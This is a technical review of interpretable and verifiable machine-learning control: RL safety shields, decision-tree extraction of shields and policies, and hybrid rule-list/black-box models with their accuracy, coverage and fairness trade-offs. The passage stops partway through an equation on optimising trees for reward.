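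Ball speed and height vary continuously, so Brorholt and colleagues divide them into a grid of 1,430,000 cells. To find which cells the ball can reach from a given cell, their tool simulates the ball from nine points in that cell instead of calculating the answer exactly, so it may miss a dangerous case. The 10,000 safe runs put the chance of failure in a run below about 0.05%, with 99% confidence. This is strong statistical evidence, but not the proof that an exact computation would provide.

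### Shields that permit some risk

If every action carries some risk, a shield that allows none may leave the agent with nothing to do. Probabilistic shields instead permit actions up to a chosen level of risk. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s, over the next h steps, as

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

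The sum is over all possible next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching each one. The last factor is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky one.

One example is a frozen lake with holes, where each move has a 5% chance of slipping in another direction. With a risk threshold of ε = 0.075, the shield blocks one northward move because its risk is 0.08. But the threshold applies to each decision, not to the whole journey, so an agent that takes a 5% risk 14 separate times has about a 51% chance of falling in, even though the shield permits every move.

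In a similar test, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents crossing a grid without slipping into lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents reached high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, so its reward alone would have been a poor guide to its safety.

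### Too many states and wrong models

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 11 possible distances and four speeds, the wall example has 44 states. If the rule also forbids collisions between vehicles, the model has to track the vehicles together, which gives 44² = 1,936 states for two vehicles and about 7.3 billion for six. Sensors that can't tell some states apart make this worse, because the shield then has to work with sets of possible states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that the number of these sets also grows exponentially, so it builds the shield from smaller shields.

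Choosing better variables can make a shield much faster to compute. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed, they needed only 1,300 cells, and the computation took 5 seconds instead of 218. Leaving out variables also helps, but they warn that omitting one that affects safety can make the shield unsound.

A wrong model voids the guarantee, as it did for the car on a wet road. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on. They reason that the controller only has to work in environments that fit the model. An auditor should ask whether the system records behavior that the model rules out, because it is direct evidence that the model is wrong.

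Engineers seldom know in advance the probabilities that a shield needs, according to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper's method estimates sets of possible probabilities from samples and computes a shield for the worst case among them. The guarantee then holds with high confidence instead of certainty. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates both the model and the shield during training.

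Guarantees become even weaker when a neural network replaces the model. *RECREG* (2026) includes a version that learns to estimate danger directly, and reports that it reduced violations in tests with deep networks but did not eliminate them. In *ProSh* (2025), the safety guarantee has a slack of γ/(1 − γ) times the learning error, where γ is a discount factor for future costs. If γ is 0.99, the slack is 99 times the error. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Trustworthy* (2025), Quint calculates paths that are "provably safe with respect to the learned model", but this does not establish how closely that model matches the real system.

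### Turning a table into a tree

A computed shield is usually a table that lists the permitted actions for each state. A table with a million rows is too long for a person to read, but many neighbouring rows are the same. If the wall example had 1,000 possible distances, its table would cover 4,000 states, but three conditions would describe the whole shield: speed 1 needs at least one free cell, speed 2 at least three, and speed 3 at least six.

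Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, present a tool that finds such conditions and arranges them in a decision tree:

1. If all states in the table have the same permitted actions, the tool creates an endpoint with those actions.
2. Otherwise, it looks for the predicate that splits the table into the two most uniform parts.
3. It repeats the procedure on each part.

The tool measures how uniform the labels are by their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of rows with a given label. Entropy is zero when all rows have the same label. The tool keeps splitting the rows until every endpoint is exact, whereas a tree in ordinary machine learning only approximates its data. The finished tree therefore permits the same actions as the table and keeps the table's guarantee.

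The tool can also keep just one permitted action per state, preferring actions that occur often. These are some of its results with simple threshold predicates:

| Controller | States in table | Endpoints, all permitted actions | Endpoints, one action per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating for 10 rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
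| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 98 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | table already had one |

The heating tree with four endpoints amounts to two thermostats. One heater is on when the second room is at 20.625 degrees or below, and the other follows the same rule for the fifth room. The building therefore needs two temperature sensors instead of ten. The tree for the aircraft is as unreadable as the table.

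A tree with one action per state is still safe, but it can't serve as a shield because it leaves the network nothing to choose. It may also perform badly. For example, the cruise-control tree with two endpoints brakes until the car reaches its minimum speed.

In *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021), an expert can suggest predicates based on the physics of the problem. For cruise control, one predicate tests whether the car would keep its distance if it accelerated for one step and then braked, while the car in front braked the whole time. With these predicates, a tree containing every permitted action has 11 nodes, counting both questions and endpoints, compared with 987 for the tree with simple thresholds.

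Reading a small tree can also reveal errors in the model. Ashok and colleagues noticed that their cruise controller braked when the car in front was far away, and traced this to a bug in the model. Checking the shield against the model would not have found the bug, because the controller was correct for that model.

Rieder and colleagues split the explanation of a shield into several trees. The first shows whether the current state is safe, critical, dangerous or already in violation. The second shows which actions the shield permits in states of that kind, and the third traces how a blocked action could lead to a violation. For a simulated three-lane motorway, the shield's table has 232,216 entries and a single tree has 555 nodes. Their first tree has 57 nodes and the second averages about 45. They measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work.

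## How are cases split between a readable model and a black box, and what does it cost?

A shield limits the network's choices in every state, whereas a routing design lets an interpretable model decide some cases and sends the rest to a black box. Most routing systems make predictions from tables of records about defendants, bank customers or websites, so researchers can usually measure how much accuracy is lost when the interpretable model decides more cases.

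### Two questions about the recidivism rules

The predictor of reoffending described earlier has three rules and sends everyone they don't cover to a random forest. Suppose an auditor asks whether the system ever predicts reoffending for someone aged 30 or over with no prior crimes. The first rule predicts no reoffending for all of these people, so the answer is no. The auditor needs neither data nor access to the forest, and the answer stays the same if the builders replace the forest.

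If the auditor asks the same question about people under 30 without prior crimes, reading the rules won't answer it, because the forest decides all of these cases. The auditor could run the forest on such people's records, but this would only show its predictions for those records.

The forest makes every prediction of reoffending except those the second rule makes for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes. A court could therefore give a readable reason for many favourable predictions, but it could give one for an unfavourable prediction only if the person was in that group.

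Coverage depends on the population as well as the rules. Suppose that in one county 60% of defendants match the first rule (30 or over with at most three prior crimes) and another 2% match the second, so the rules cover 62%. In a county with younger defendants, where 30% match the first rule and 2% the second, the same rules cover only 32%. Coverage measured on the builder's data may therefore not hold where the system is used.

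### Finding the rules

Ferry and colleagues express the aim of training as a score to minimise:

score = errors / N + λ × number of rules + β × share of cases deferred

Here N is the number of training cases, and the errors are those of the whole hybrid. The builders choose λ, the penalty for each rule, and β, the penalty for deferral.

Suppose a hybrid with three rules makes 200 errors on 1,000 cases, and the rules cover 600 of them. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the score is 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.25. A fourth rule would cover another 100 cases but cause four more errors. This would raise the score to 0.204 + 0.04 + 0.015 = 0.259, so the three-rule version is better. If β is 0.2 instead, the fourth rule lowers the score from 0.31 to 0.304 and is worth adding.

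Tong Wang's Hybrid Rule Sets, from 2019, start with an existing black box and add two sets of rules. A case that matches any rule in the first set gets the answer "yes". A case that matches only rules in the second set gets "no", and the black box decides the rest. The algorithm searches for good sets by changing the rules at random.

Users of this method can influence coverage only through β, and Ferry and colleagues found this control unreliable. On census income data, coverage jumped from 0 to 0.5 when β reached about 0.01. Repeated runs with identical settings also produced different coverage.

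Pan, Wang and Hara proposed Companion Rule Lists in 2020 to give users more choice. Their method produces one ordered list, and the black box can take over after any rule in it, so a list of three rules gives three hybrids with increasing coverage. The method scores a list by the area under its curve of accuracy against coverage, which favors lists that stay accurate as coverage grows. But its search is random, and when Ferry and colleagues tested it on the Florida data, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage had to accept about 75% in half of the runs.

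Ferry and colleagues' method, HybridCORELS, lets the user set the minimum share of training cases that the rules must cover. The score still includes the penalty β, but β is so small that it only breaks ties. HybridCORELS extends CORELS, the algorithm Angelino and colleagues used to find the Florida rule list.

HybridCORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each list, it calculates a lower bound on the score of any longer list that starts with the same rules:

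bound = (errors the rules already make + unavoidable errors in the remaining cases) / N + λ × (number of rules + 1)

Errors are unavoidable when people with identical records have different outcomes. The algorithm discards every longer version of the list without examining it if the bound is no better than the best score so far. For example, if two rules already make 230 errors on 1,000 cases and λ is 0.01, the bound is at least 0.26, so extending these rules can't beat another list that scores 0.25.

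### Which part to train first

HybridCORELS has two versions. The first trains the black box before searching for rules, as Hybrid Rule Sets and Companion Rule Lists do. The search can then favour rules that correct the black box's mistakes, because the black box's predictions for the training cases are already fixed. A company can also use this version to add rules to a network it already has.

The second version finds the rules first and then trains the black box on all the cases, with extra weight on the deferred ones. An error on a deferred case counts e^α times as much as an error on any other case, or about 2.7 times as much when α = 1 and 7.4 times as much when α = 2. Ferry and colleagues found that moderate extra weight usually made the black box more accurate on the deferred cases, by up to 2.27 percentage points. Too much weight sometimes caused overfitting when the rules left few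 cases for the black box.

If the search finishes, HybridCORELS certifies that its rules are optimal. For the first version, this means that no other list made from a fixed set of candidate rules has a better score on the training data with the same black box and minimum coverage. In the experiments, the set contained at most 300 rules with one or two conditions each. If the company retrains its black box, the certificate no longer applies, because the algorithm computed it from the old predictions.

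The second version's certificate doesn't depend on a particular black box, but it proves less. It shows that the rules give the best possible score if the black box makes no avoidable errors, and real black boxes make some.

The auditor's answer about people aged 30 or over follows from the first rule, so it doesn't require a certificate that no better list exists.

### Trees that can defer

Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, use decision trees instead of rule lists. Each endpoint of a defer tree either gives a prediction or passes the case on. To train a tree, their algorithm tries to minimise

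τ × (number of endpoints − 1) + Σ wᵢ × (errorᵢ + η × deferredᵢ)

The sum is over all training cases, and wᵢ is the weight of case i. The term errorᵢ is 1 if the final prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise, and deferredᵢ is 1 if the tree defers the case and 0 otherwise. The constants τ and η are the penalties for an extra endpoint and for a deferral.

Suppose 200 cases of weight 1 reach an endpoint, and the correct answer is "yes" for 150 of them. Predicting "yes" for all 200 causes 50 errors, a loss of 50. If the black box makes 20 errors on the same cases, deferring them gives a loss of 20 + 200η. That is 40 when η = 0.1, so the tree should defer, and 60 when η = 0.2, so it should predict. Setting η = 0.1 means that the builders would accept up to one extra error to keep ten cases out of the black box.

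Heile and colleagues put several of these trees in a row. The cases that the first tree defers go to the second, and only those that every tree defers reach the black box. The training works as follows:

1. Fit a black box to all training cases, each with a weight of 1.
2. Fit a defer tree as if its deferred cases went straight to this black box.
3. Keep the weight of the deferred cases at 1. Reduce the weight of every other case to (1 − μ) × (1 + distance)^(−γ), where the distance is how far the case is from the deferred region.
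4. Fit a new black box and a new tree with these weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no deferred cases remain, their number stops falling or the sequence reaches a maximum length, which was six trees in the experiments.

The last black box decides the remaining cases. Steps 3 and 4 train the later models mainly on difficult cases, but also give some weight to similar cases outside the deferred region. For example, with μ = 0.2 and γ = 1, a case at a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.4. Training only on the deferred cases would leave the later models with few examples, and they might overfit.

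A second tree can help even when extending the first isn't worthwhile. All deferred cases arrive at the second tree together, so it can test a condition once for all of them. An extended first tree would have to repeat the test at each endpoint.

The readable part can be quite small. One example, which predicts whether demand for hired bicycles is above its median, uses two trees with 13 endpoints in total. Heile and colleagues also prove that any such sequence of trees is equivalent to an ordered rule list with one rule for each endpoint that gives a prediction. Their example for detecting phishing websites has nine rules, which an auditor can read in the same way as the recidivism rules.

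### How many cases need a black box?

Heile and colleagues compared their trees with XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted tree ensembles, on 25 datasets of 108 to 53,940 cases. When the trees deferred about 40% of cases to XGBoost, the combination came within two percentage points of XGBoost alone on every dataset. The earlier hybrid methods had to defer most cases to get that close.

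These are some of the results when the trees could defer at most 25% of cases:

| Dataset | Single tree, no deferral (% correct) | Defer trees with XGBoost (% correct) | XGBoost alone (% correct) | Cases deferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike (demand for hired bicycles) | 93.5 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 15.4 |
| California (house prices) | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 21.1 |
| Phishing (fraudulent websites) | 95.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 18.7 |
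| Wine (quality of at least 7) | 83.4 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 19.8 |
| Compas (reoffending in Florida) | 67.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 12.3 |
| Rl (from a machine-learning competition) | 76.1 | 79.7 | 82.8 | 14.4 |

The defer trees closed about nine tenths of the gap between the single tree and XGBoost on Bike, but only about half of it on Rl, where they were still three points behind XGBoost. Heile and colleagues don't say what the Rl data measure, so it is hard to tell why the dataset is difficult.

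The 40% figure reflects the hardest datasets. On 17 of the 25, a single tree's average accuracy was within two points of XGBoost's without any deferral. A two-point gap can still matter, since it means 200 extra errors in 10,000 decisions.

The size of the readable part also affects the result. These are four of the settings Heile and colleagues tried on Churn, where the task is to predict which customers will leave a company:

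| Average number of endpoints | Cases deferred (%) | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 41.4 | 9.0 | 95.9 |
| 7.6 | 26.9 | 95.0 |
| 36.6 | 0 | 94.8 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 92.0 |

A builder who wants a very small model here must either defer about a quarter of the cases to the black box or lose almost four points of accuracy. Coverage is therefore a poor guide to readability unless the model's size is also reported.

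The advantage of defer trees over HybridCORELS may be smaller than it appears, because HybridCORELS had only ten minutes to find rules for each setting and its black box had to use the yes-or-no conditions prepared for the rules instead of the original data. Heile and colleagues also chose settings using the share of test cases deferred, although not the test accuracy. When they used the training data instead, the results were nearly the same except on the smallest dataset.

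Most of the experiments used XGBoost as the black box, but Heile and colleagues also tried TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, on five datasets. With at most 25% of cases deferred, the hybrid was no more than 0.7 points less accurate than TabPFN alone. On Phishing, both had an accuracy of 97.5%.

### Why errors concentrate in the deferred cases

A hybrid's black box usually has a much higher error rate than its rules. When Heile and colleagues tested single defer trees, the error rates were:

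| Dataset | Error in cases the tree decided (%) | Error in deferred cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.7 | 11.8 |
| Bike | 1.6 | 14.9 |
| Wine | 4.7 | 19.5 |
| Rl | 16.6 | 24.3 |
| Compas | 31.6 | 36.2 |

The main reason is that training keeps a case in the readable part if a short rule does about as well as the black box, so the easy cases stay there and the difficult ones go to the black box. The original XGBoost model, which Heile and colleagues trained on all cases equally, was about as accurate on the difficult cases as the retrained version. On Bike, the original was correct for 80.9% of the cases that the full sequence of trees deferred, and the retrained version for 80.8%.

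Heile and colleagues also suggest overfitting as a cause. A black box may do unusually well on some training cases by chance. A simple tree can't match those results, so it learns to defer similar cases to the black box, which then does worse on new ones. One of their tests gives some reason to doubt that this is the main problem. They trained defer trees using black-box predictions for cases the black box hadn't seen, which should have exposed such lucky results. Accuracy didn't improve, and on most datasets it fell slightly.

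Even a small share of deferred cases can account for most of a system's errors. On Bike, the full sequence of trees deferred about 15% of cases to the black box, which got about 19% of them wrong. Those errors made up more than half of the system's total. A company that published only the accuracy of its rules would make the system look much better than it is.

The difference in readability is just as large. Matching XGBoost to within two points took an average of at most 7.5 yes-or-no tests per case in the readable part, even when the trees could defer up to half of the cases. A deferred Bike case also went through 5,319 tests in the retrained XGBoost model. Heile and colleagues could reduce this to 3,241 by removing tests that can't affect the deferred region, but that is still too many for anyone to follow.

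### Is there a trade-off at all?

In 2019, Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of prior crimes. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when such data is carefully prepared. People who can read a model can find mistakes in the data and correct them. The Florida rule list, which she helped develop, supports her argument because its accuracy is close to that of COMPAS.

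Later papers by Rudin and others argue that noise is one explanation for such results. Suppose 40% of people with a certain record reoffend, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 60%. On average, no model can be right about more than 60% of these people, and the rule "predict no reoffending" already achieves this. A more complex model can only learn coincidences in the training data. When outcomes are noisy, many models are therefore about equally accurate, and there is a good chance that a simple one is among them. The Compas results fit this explanation, since XGBoost beats a single tree by only 0.3 points.

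Results on noise-free datasets are mixed. One dataset contains finished games of tic-tac-toe, where the board fully determines whether a player has won. XGBoost classified every test case correctly, while a single tree classified 93.8% correctly. In another dataset, the answer is "yes" if exactly two of six attributes have the value 1, and both models were always correct.

The tic-tac-toe gap also doesn't prove that the task needs a black box. Eight rules, one for each row, column and diagonal, would identify every win. Heile and colleagues' algorithm, which doesn't guarantee the best possible tree, didn't find a single tree as good as those rules. A failed search for an accurate readable model can't show that none exists. When a company claims that it needs a black box, an auditor should ask which readable models it tried and how thoroughly it searched.

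On some datasets, however, a single tree still did worse than XGBoost, by 6.6 points on Rl and 5.2 points on Wine. Heile and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept that a gap remains outside noisy domains. This is a narrower position than calling the trade-off a myth, although a better readable model could still close the gap on those datasets.

The gap also depends on the black box. On Churn, a single tree was correct in 94.2% of cases, XGBoost in 95.7% and TabPFN in 97.2%. Replacing XGBoost with TabPFN therefore widens the gap from 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

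Ferry and colleagues propose measuring the trade-off on each dataset by training hybrids at many levels of coverage. Their theoretical analysis suggests that a hybrid might do better than a black box alone, because rules for the easy cases reduce overfitting. But their formula gives only a loose upper limit on the chance of a large error, and they warn against using it to choose the coverage in practice. Heile and colleagues found hybrids slightly ahead of XGBoost, for example by 98.49% to 98.45% on the Pol dataset, but this difference is too small to mean much.

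These results don't carry over to photographs or ordinary text. In a table, a rule can use a column such as age directly. An image classifier's inputs are pixel brightness values, and a reader can't tell what is in the picture from a rule such as "pixel 4,812 is brighter than 0.6". If the object moves slightly, its parts also fall on different pixels. In text, "good" means something different after "not", so a rule about single words can easily fail.

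Two of the 25 datasets come from telescope images and emails. People had already converted both into columns, such as the length of a bright patch or the frequency of a word. A single tree was still about three points behind XGBoost on each. A neural network could do the conversion instead, but the rules would then depend on its accuracy. The results also don't show how far a tree would fall behind when controlling a machine, where one error changes the situations that follow.

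### Who gets a readable decision

Two systems with the same coverage may give readable decisions to very different people. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this with interpretability coverage disparity, which is the difference in coverage between the demographic groups with the highest and lowest coverage.

Suppose the three recidivism rules decide 70% of cases for defendants aged 30 or over, 3% for those aged 26 to 29 and 1% for those aged 18 to 25. The disparity is 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69. The calculation doesn't use the predictions, so the disparity can be large even if the system is equally accurate for every age group.

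Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested Hybrid Rule Sets, Companion Rule Lists and both versions of HybridCORELS. They used the Florida data (7,214 records), census income data (48,842) and an employment survey (208,358), and compared groups by age, gender and race. They trained each method 10,010 times on each dataset, mostly on random resamples of the training data, and kept the models that were about as accurate as a reference model with similar coverage. This let them check whether a disparity was peculiar to one model.

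They found substantial disparities in nearly all settings. Some were close to 1, meaning the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. With Hybrid Rule Sets on the Florida data, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than the other racial groups.

The disparities were usually largest when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%. This is partly arithmetic. If two groups are the same size and overall coverage is 5%, the disparity can't exceed 0.1, whereas at 50% it can reach 1. But these middle levels are also where a hybrid makes substantial use of both the readable model and the black box.

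Individuals can also end up with the black box by chance. For each person, Jabbar Zare and colleagues calculated the share f of similarly accurate models whose rules cover that person. Their measure of arbitrariness is

1 − 2 × |f − ½|

A person's arbitrariness score is 0 if all the models treat them the same way, and 1 if the rules cover them in exactly half of the models. Arbitrariness was highest at middle levels of coverage. If a person with a high score asks why a black box rather than the rules decided their case, the reason may be that the builders happened to train on one sample of records instead of another.

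To reduce the disparities, Jabbar Zare and colleagues modified HybridCORELS to accept a rule list only if the disparity in the training data is at most 0.05. Disparities in the test data also fell substantially, while accuracy hardly changed and the lists needed few or no extra rules. This is good evidence that builders can often avoid large disparities without much loss of accuracy or simplicity, at least with these two methods and three datasets.

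The limit often made the predictions themselves more equal too. On the Florida data, the researchers tightened the limit on the gender disparity from 0.25 to 0.05. At the highest levels of coverage, this had two effects with the version of HybridCORELS that trains the black box first:

- Among people who did reoffend, the difference between men and women in the share the system correctly identified fell from about 0.25 to 0.18.
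- The difference in the share of all men and all women predicted to reoffend fell from about 0.22 to 0.16.

The improvement wasn't consistent across datasets, and the limit had little effect on arbitrariness. The limit equalises coverage between groups, but chance can still determine which members of a group the rules cover.

An auditor can calculate the disparity without access to either model, using only a log of which model decided each case and a record of each person's group, though many companies may not collect group data. Equal coverage doesn't guarantee equal benefit, and Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether more coverage helps disadvantaged groups understand decisions. A readable decision may also be unwelcome. Under the three recidivism rules, the only people under 30 who get a readable decision are those the system predicts will reoffend.

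## Can a decision tree take a neural network's place as controller?

A routing system still needs its black box for the difficult cases. Policy extraction removes it by replacing the network with a decision tree, as in the heating example. (A policy is the function by which a controller chooses an action in each state.)

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a widely used method for doing this.

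### Learning from the tree's own mistakes

The obvious way to copy a network is to record it at work and fit a tree to the recording. But a recording of a good driver contains few near-crashes. A tree that steers slightly differently soon takes the car to positions that aren't in the recording, and it has no examples of how to recover from them. An older method, DAgger, therefore lets the tree drive and uses the network only to correct it. VIPER adds a weighting step to DAgger, and each round works as follows:

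1. The latest tree controls the system for several runs. In the first round, the network does.
2. For every state in those runs, the network supplies the action it would have taken.
3. The algorithm adds these pairs of states and actions to the data from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a new sample from all the data and favours states where a wrong action could cost the most.
5. A standard tree-fitting program fits a new tree to this sample.

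At the end, the algorithm keeps the tree that did best in validation runs. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten games each.

There is good evidence for letting the tree act during training while the network labels each situation with the action it would have taken, as in DAgger. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares ways of imitating a network across roughly 40,000 extracted policies and reports that copying recordings of the network was less efficient than DAgger.

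### Which mistakes matter

The weight in step 4 is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards if the network chooses every action. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the system takes action a first and the network chooses every action after that. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the expected reward lost through the worst single mistake in that state.

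When the car is 200 m from an obstacle and approaching at 20 m/s, one wrong action hardly matters. If V is 100 and the lowest Q is 99, the state's weight is 1. At 42 m, a tenth of a second of full acceleration makes a crash unavoidable. If V is 90 and the lowest Q is 0 there, the weight is 90, so VIPER samples this state 90 times as often as the first.

Plain DAgger treats all disagreements with the network as equally bad, so its trees grow larger by copying choices that make little difference. Bastani and colleagues use a simple example to show that counting disagreements can be misleading. A corridor has a reward of 30 behind a door near the left end and a reward of 29.5 at the right end. The network goes left and through the door. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere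 and earns 29.5.

VIPER's weighting also provably improves the guarantee on the copy's performance, but the proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have. For trees, VIPER is a heuristic supported by experiments.

The weight is also harder to calculate for networks that output only action probabilities, not an estimate of Q. Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability instead, while *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the two highest action scores. Both substitutes measure how strongly the network favors an action, which may differ from how much the choice of action affects the outcome.

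### Tree sizes and scores

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for four simulated tasks. The trees' inputs were quantities such as positions and speeds, not pixels.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 |
| Toy Pong (one player against a wall) | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 |
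| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

In Atari Pong, plain DAgger needed a decision tree with 7,967 nodes for a perfect score of 21, about ten times as many as VIPER needed. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. Raising VIPER's score from 20 to 21 therefore took a tree about six times as large.

Later results cast doubt on how general this advantage is. Kohler and colleagues found that, on the original Atari version of Pong, weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well. They suggest several possible reasons, including that their trees use a different kind of test and were limited by number of endpoints instead of depth. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) also reports little difference between VIPER and a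 simpler version of DAgger when the trees were small.

### A losing case in toy Pong

The 31-node tree for toy Pong played perfectly in tests, but Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that it never loses. The ball bounces around a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

The proof has to cover only one trip of the ball, because if every ball that starts in the upper half returns there, the same argument applies to the next trip and the game never ends. The slowest ball moves one unit vertically per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to go down and back up. Because the ball moves in straight lines between bounces and the tree gives a fixed action in each region of states, Bastani and colleagues could write the ball's movement, the tree and the specification as a set of linear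 inequalities. They then used Z3, a program that checks whether such a set has a solution, to search for a starting state from which the ball doesn't return.

The solver Z3 found a case in which the decision tree can lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network doesn't lose from this state, so the fault came from copying the network into a tree.

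Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand and found two possible repairs. One adds a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree chose badly. The other keeps the tree and makes the paddle one unit longer. They reran the check for each repair, and Z3 found no losing case, which proves that each repaired system never loses in the model. Every check took less than about five seconds. However, the longer paddle changes the game instead of the controller, and the equivalent for a real machine might be new hardware.

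The proof does not cover the network the tree came from. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network survives this particular case, but that they can't know whether it loses in others. The proof covers the whole controller only if the tree has replaced the network, so if a company showed an auditor the verified tree but kept the network in service, the proof would not cover the system that customers use.

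The network and the tree can also both get a perfect score while lacking a property that the reward doesn't measure. In another version of cart-pole, both kept the pole up for all 200 steps, but neither was stable, because neither reliably brought the cart and pole to rest at the target. The reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to extract one from a conventional controller designed for stability instead of from the network.

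### Can anyone read 769 nodes?

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 endpoints. A person can retrace any one decision by following at most 16 questions. But to learn when the paddle moves up, they would have to find every endpoint with that action and combine the conditions on the paths to them. The half-cheetah tree is much larger, with 4,879 endpoints.

The Pong tree is easy to analyze by computer. Calculating how far a given state could change before the tree's action might change took about three seconds, while a tool for networks took between 12 seconds and more than an hour on a comparable network. Bastani and colleagues claim this verifiability in their title, but not readability. Kohler and colleagues consider VIPER's trees too large to count as interpretable.

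### Short programs that an expert can edit

Kohler and colleagues' own programs have at most 64 nodes. They stay small partly because a single question can compare two quantities, as in "Is the ball higher than the paddle?" A tree that tests one quantity at a time has to approximate this comparison with many tests, such as whether the ball is above 100 and the paddle below 100, then whether the ball is above 110 and the paddle below 110. In the Atari games the team tested, no such tree came close to the network's score at these sizes.

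With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the network on half-cheetah. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah had 9,757 nodes, but the two experiments used different networks as teachers.

A short program is also easy to correct:

- In *Seaquest*, the submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for bringing them to the surface, and the program seldom did so. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top that sends the submarine up when a diver's coordinate is above zero. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.
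- In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's height instead of the ball's. The two are 99.9% correlated in the normal game, so the error doesn't show there. In a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, it would. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's prevented the loss of performance, without retraining.

These examples show that the programs are easy to repair, but earlier research had already identified both problems, so they don't show that a reader would have noticed the problems unprompted. In a survey, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated the Pong program as more interpretable than those of three rival methods, which did not include VIPER.

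Another of their examples shows that an exact copy can be harder to understand than the original. A human expert's rule for fertilising maize gives 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. Kohler and colleagues extracted a program that always makes the same decisions, but it tests conditions such as whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5 and whether nitrogen minus biomass is below −930.64. Unlike the difference between two heights on a screen, which is a distance, these differences have no obvious meaning. A reader who saw only the program would struggle to recover the expert's schedule.

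### Teams of trees

When several machines work together, a tree that copies one network well may fail because the others run trees too. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to such teams. A simpler version in the paper trains each machine's tree separately, while networks control the others. MAVIPER instead grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level, it predicts what each finished tree would do in every training state and drops the states where too few trees would act correctly. It also averages each state's weight over the actions the other machines might take.

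In one simulated game, two defenders must cover two targets at once against an opponent who doesn't know which target is real. Separately trained defenders using decision trees at most four questions deep succeeded 33% of the time on average against a range of opponents. Training the defenders jointly raised their success rate by 44 percentage points. The jointly trained defenders each relied mainly on the position of a different target, whereas the separately trained defenders both concentrated on the real one, which also made it easier for the opponent to identify.

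Milani and colleagues also replaced one network at a time with a MAVIPER tree at most six questions deep. The team of agents kept more than 75% of its original performance in all three test environments. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) continues this work with simulated traffic lights at seven junctions in Ingolstadt.

An auditor can't tell what the team will do by reading each tree on its own. A tree six questions deep can have 64 endpoints, so three such trees can produce 64³ = 262,144 combinations of endpoints.

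### Trees without a teacher

The best small tree may behave quite differently from the best network. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, point out that a small tree trained to imitate a complex policy may use its few splits to copy decisions that aren't needed for a high reward. Several newer methods therefore optimise the tree directly for reward.

Xiong and colleagues treat this as an exact search problem. Their algorithm calculates how often the current tree visits each state and how much reward follows from there. It then looks for the tree that maximises

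Σ visits(s) × [expected reward in s + γ × expected value of the next state]

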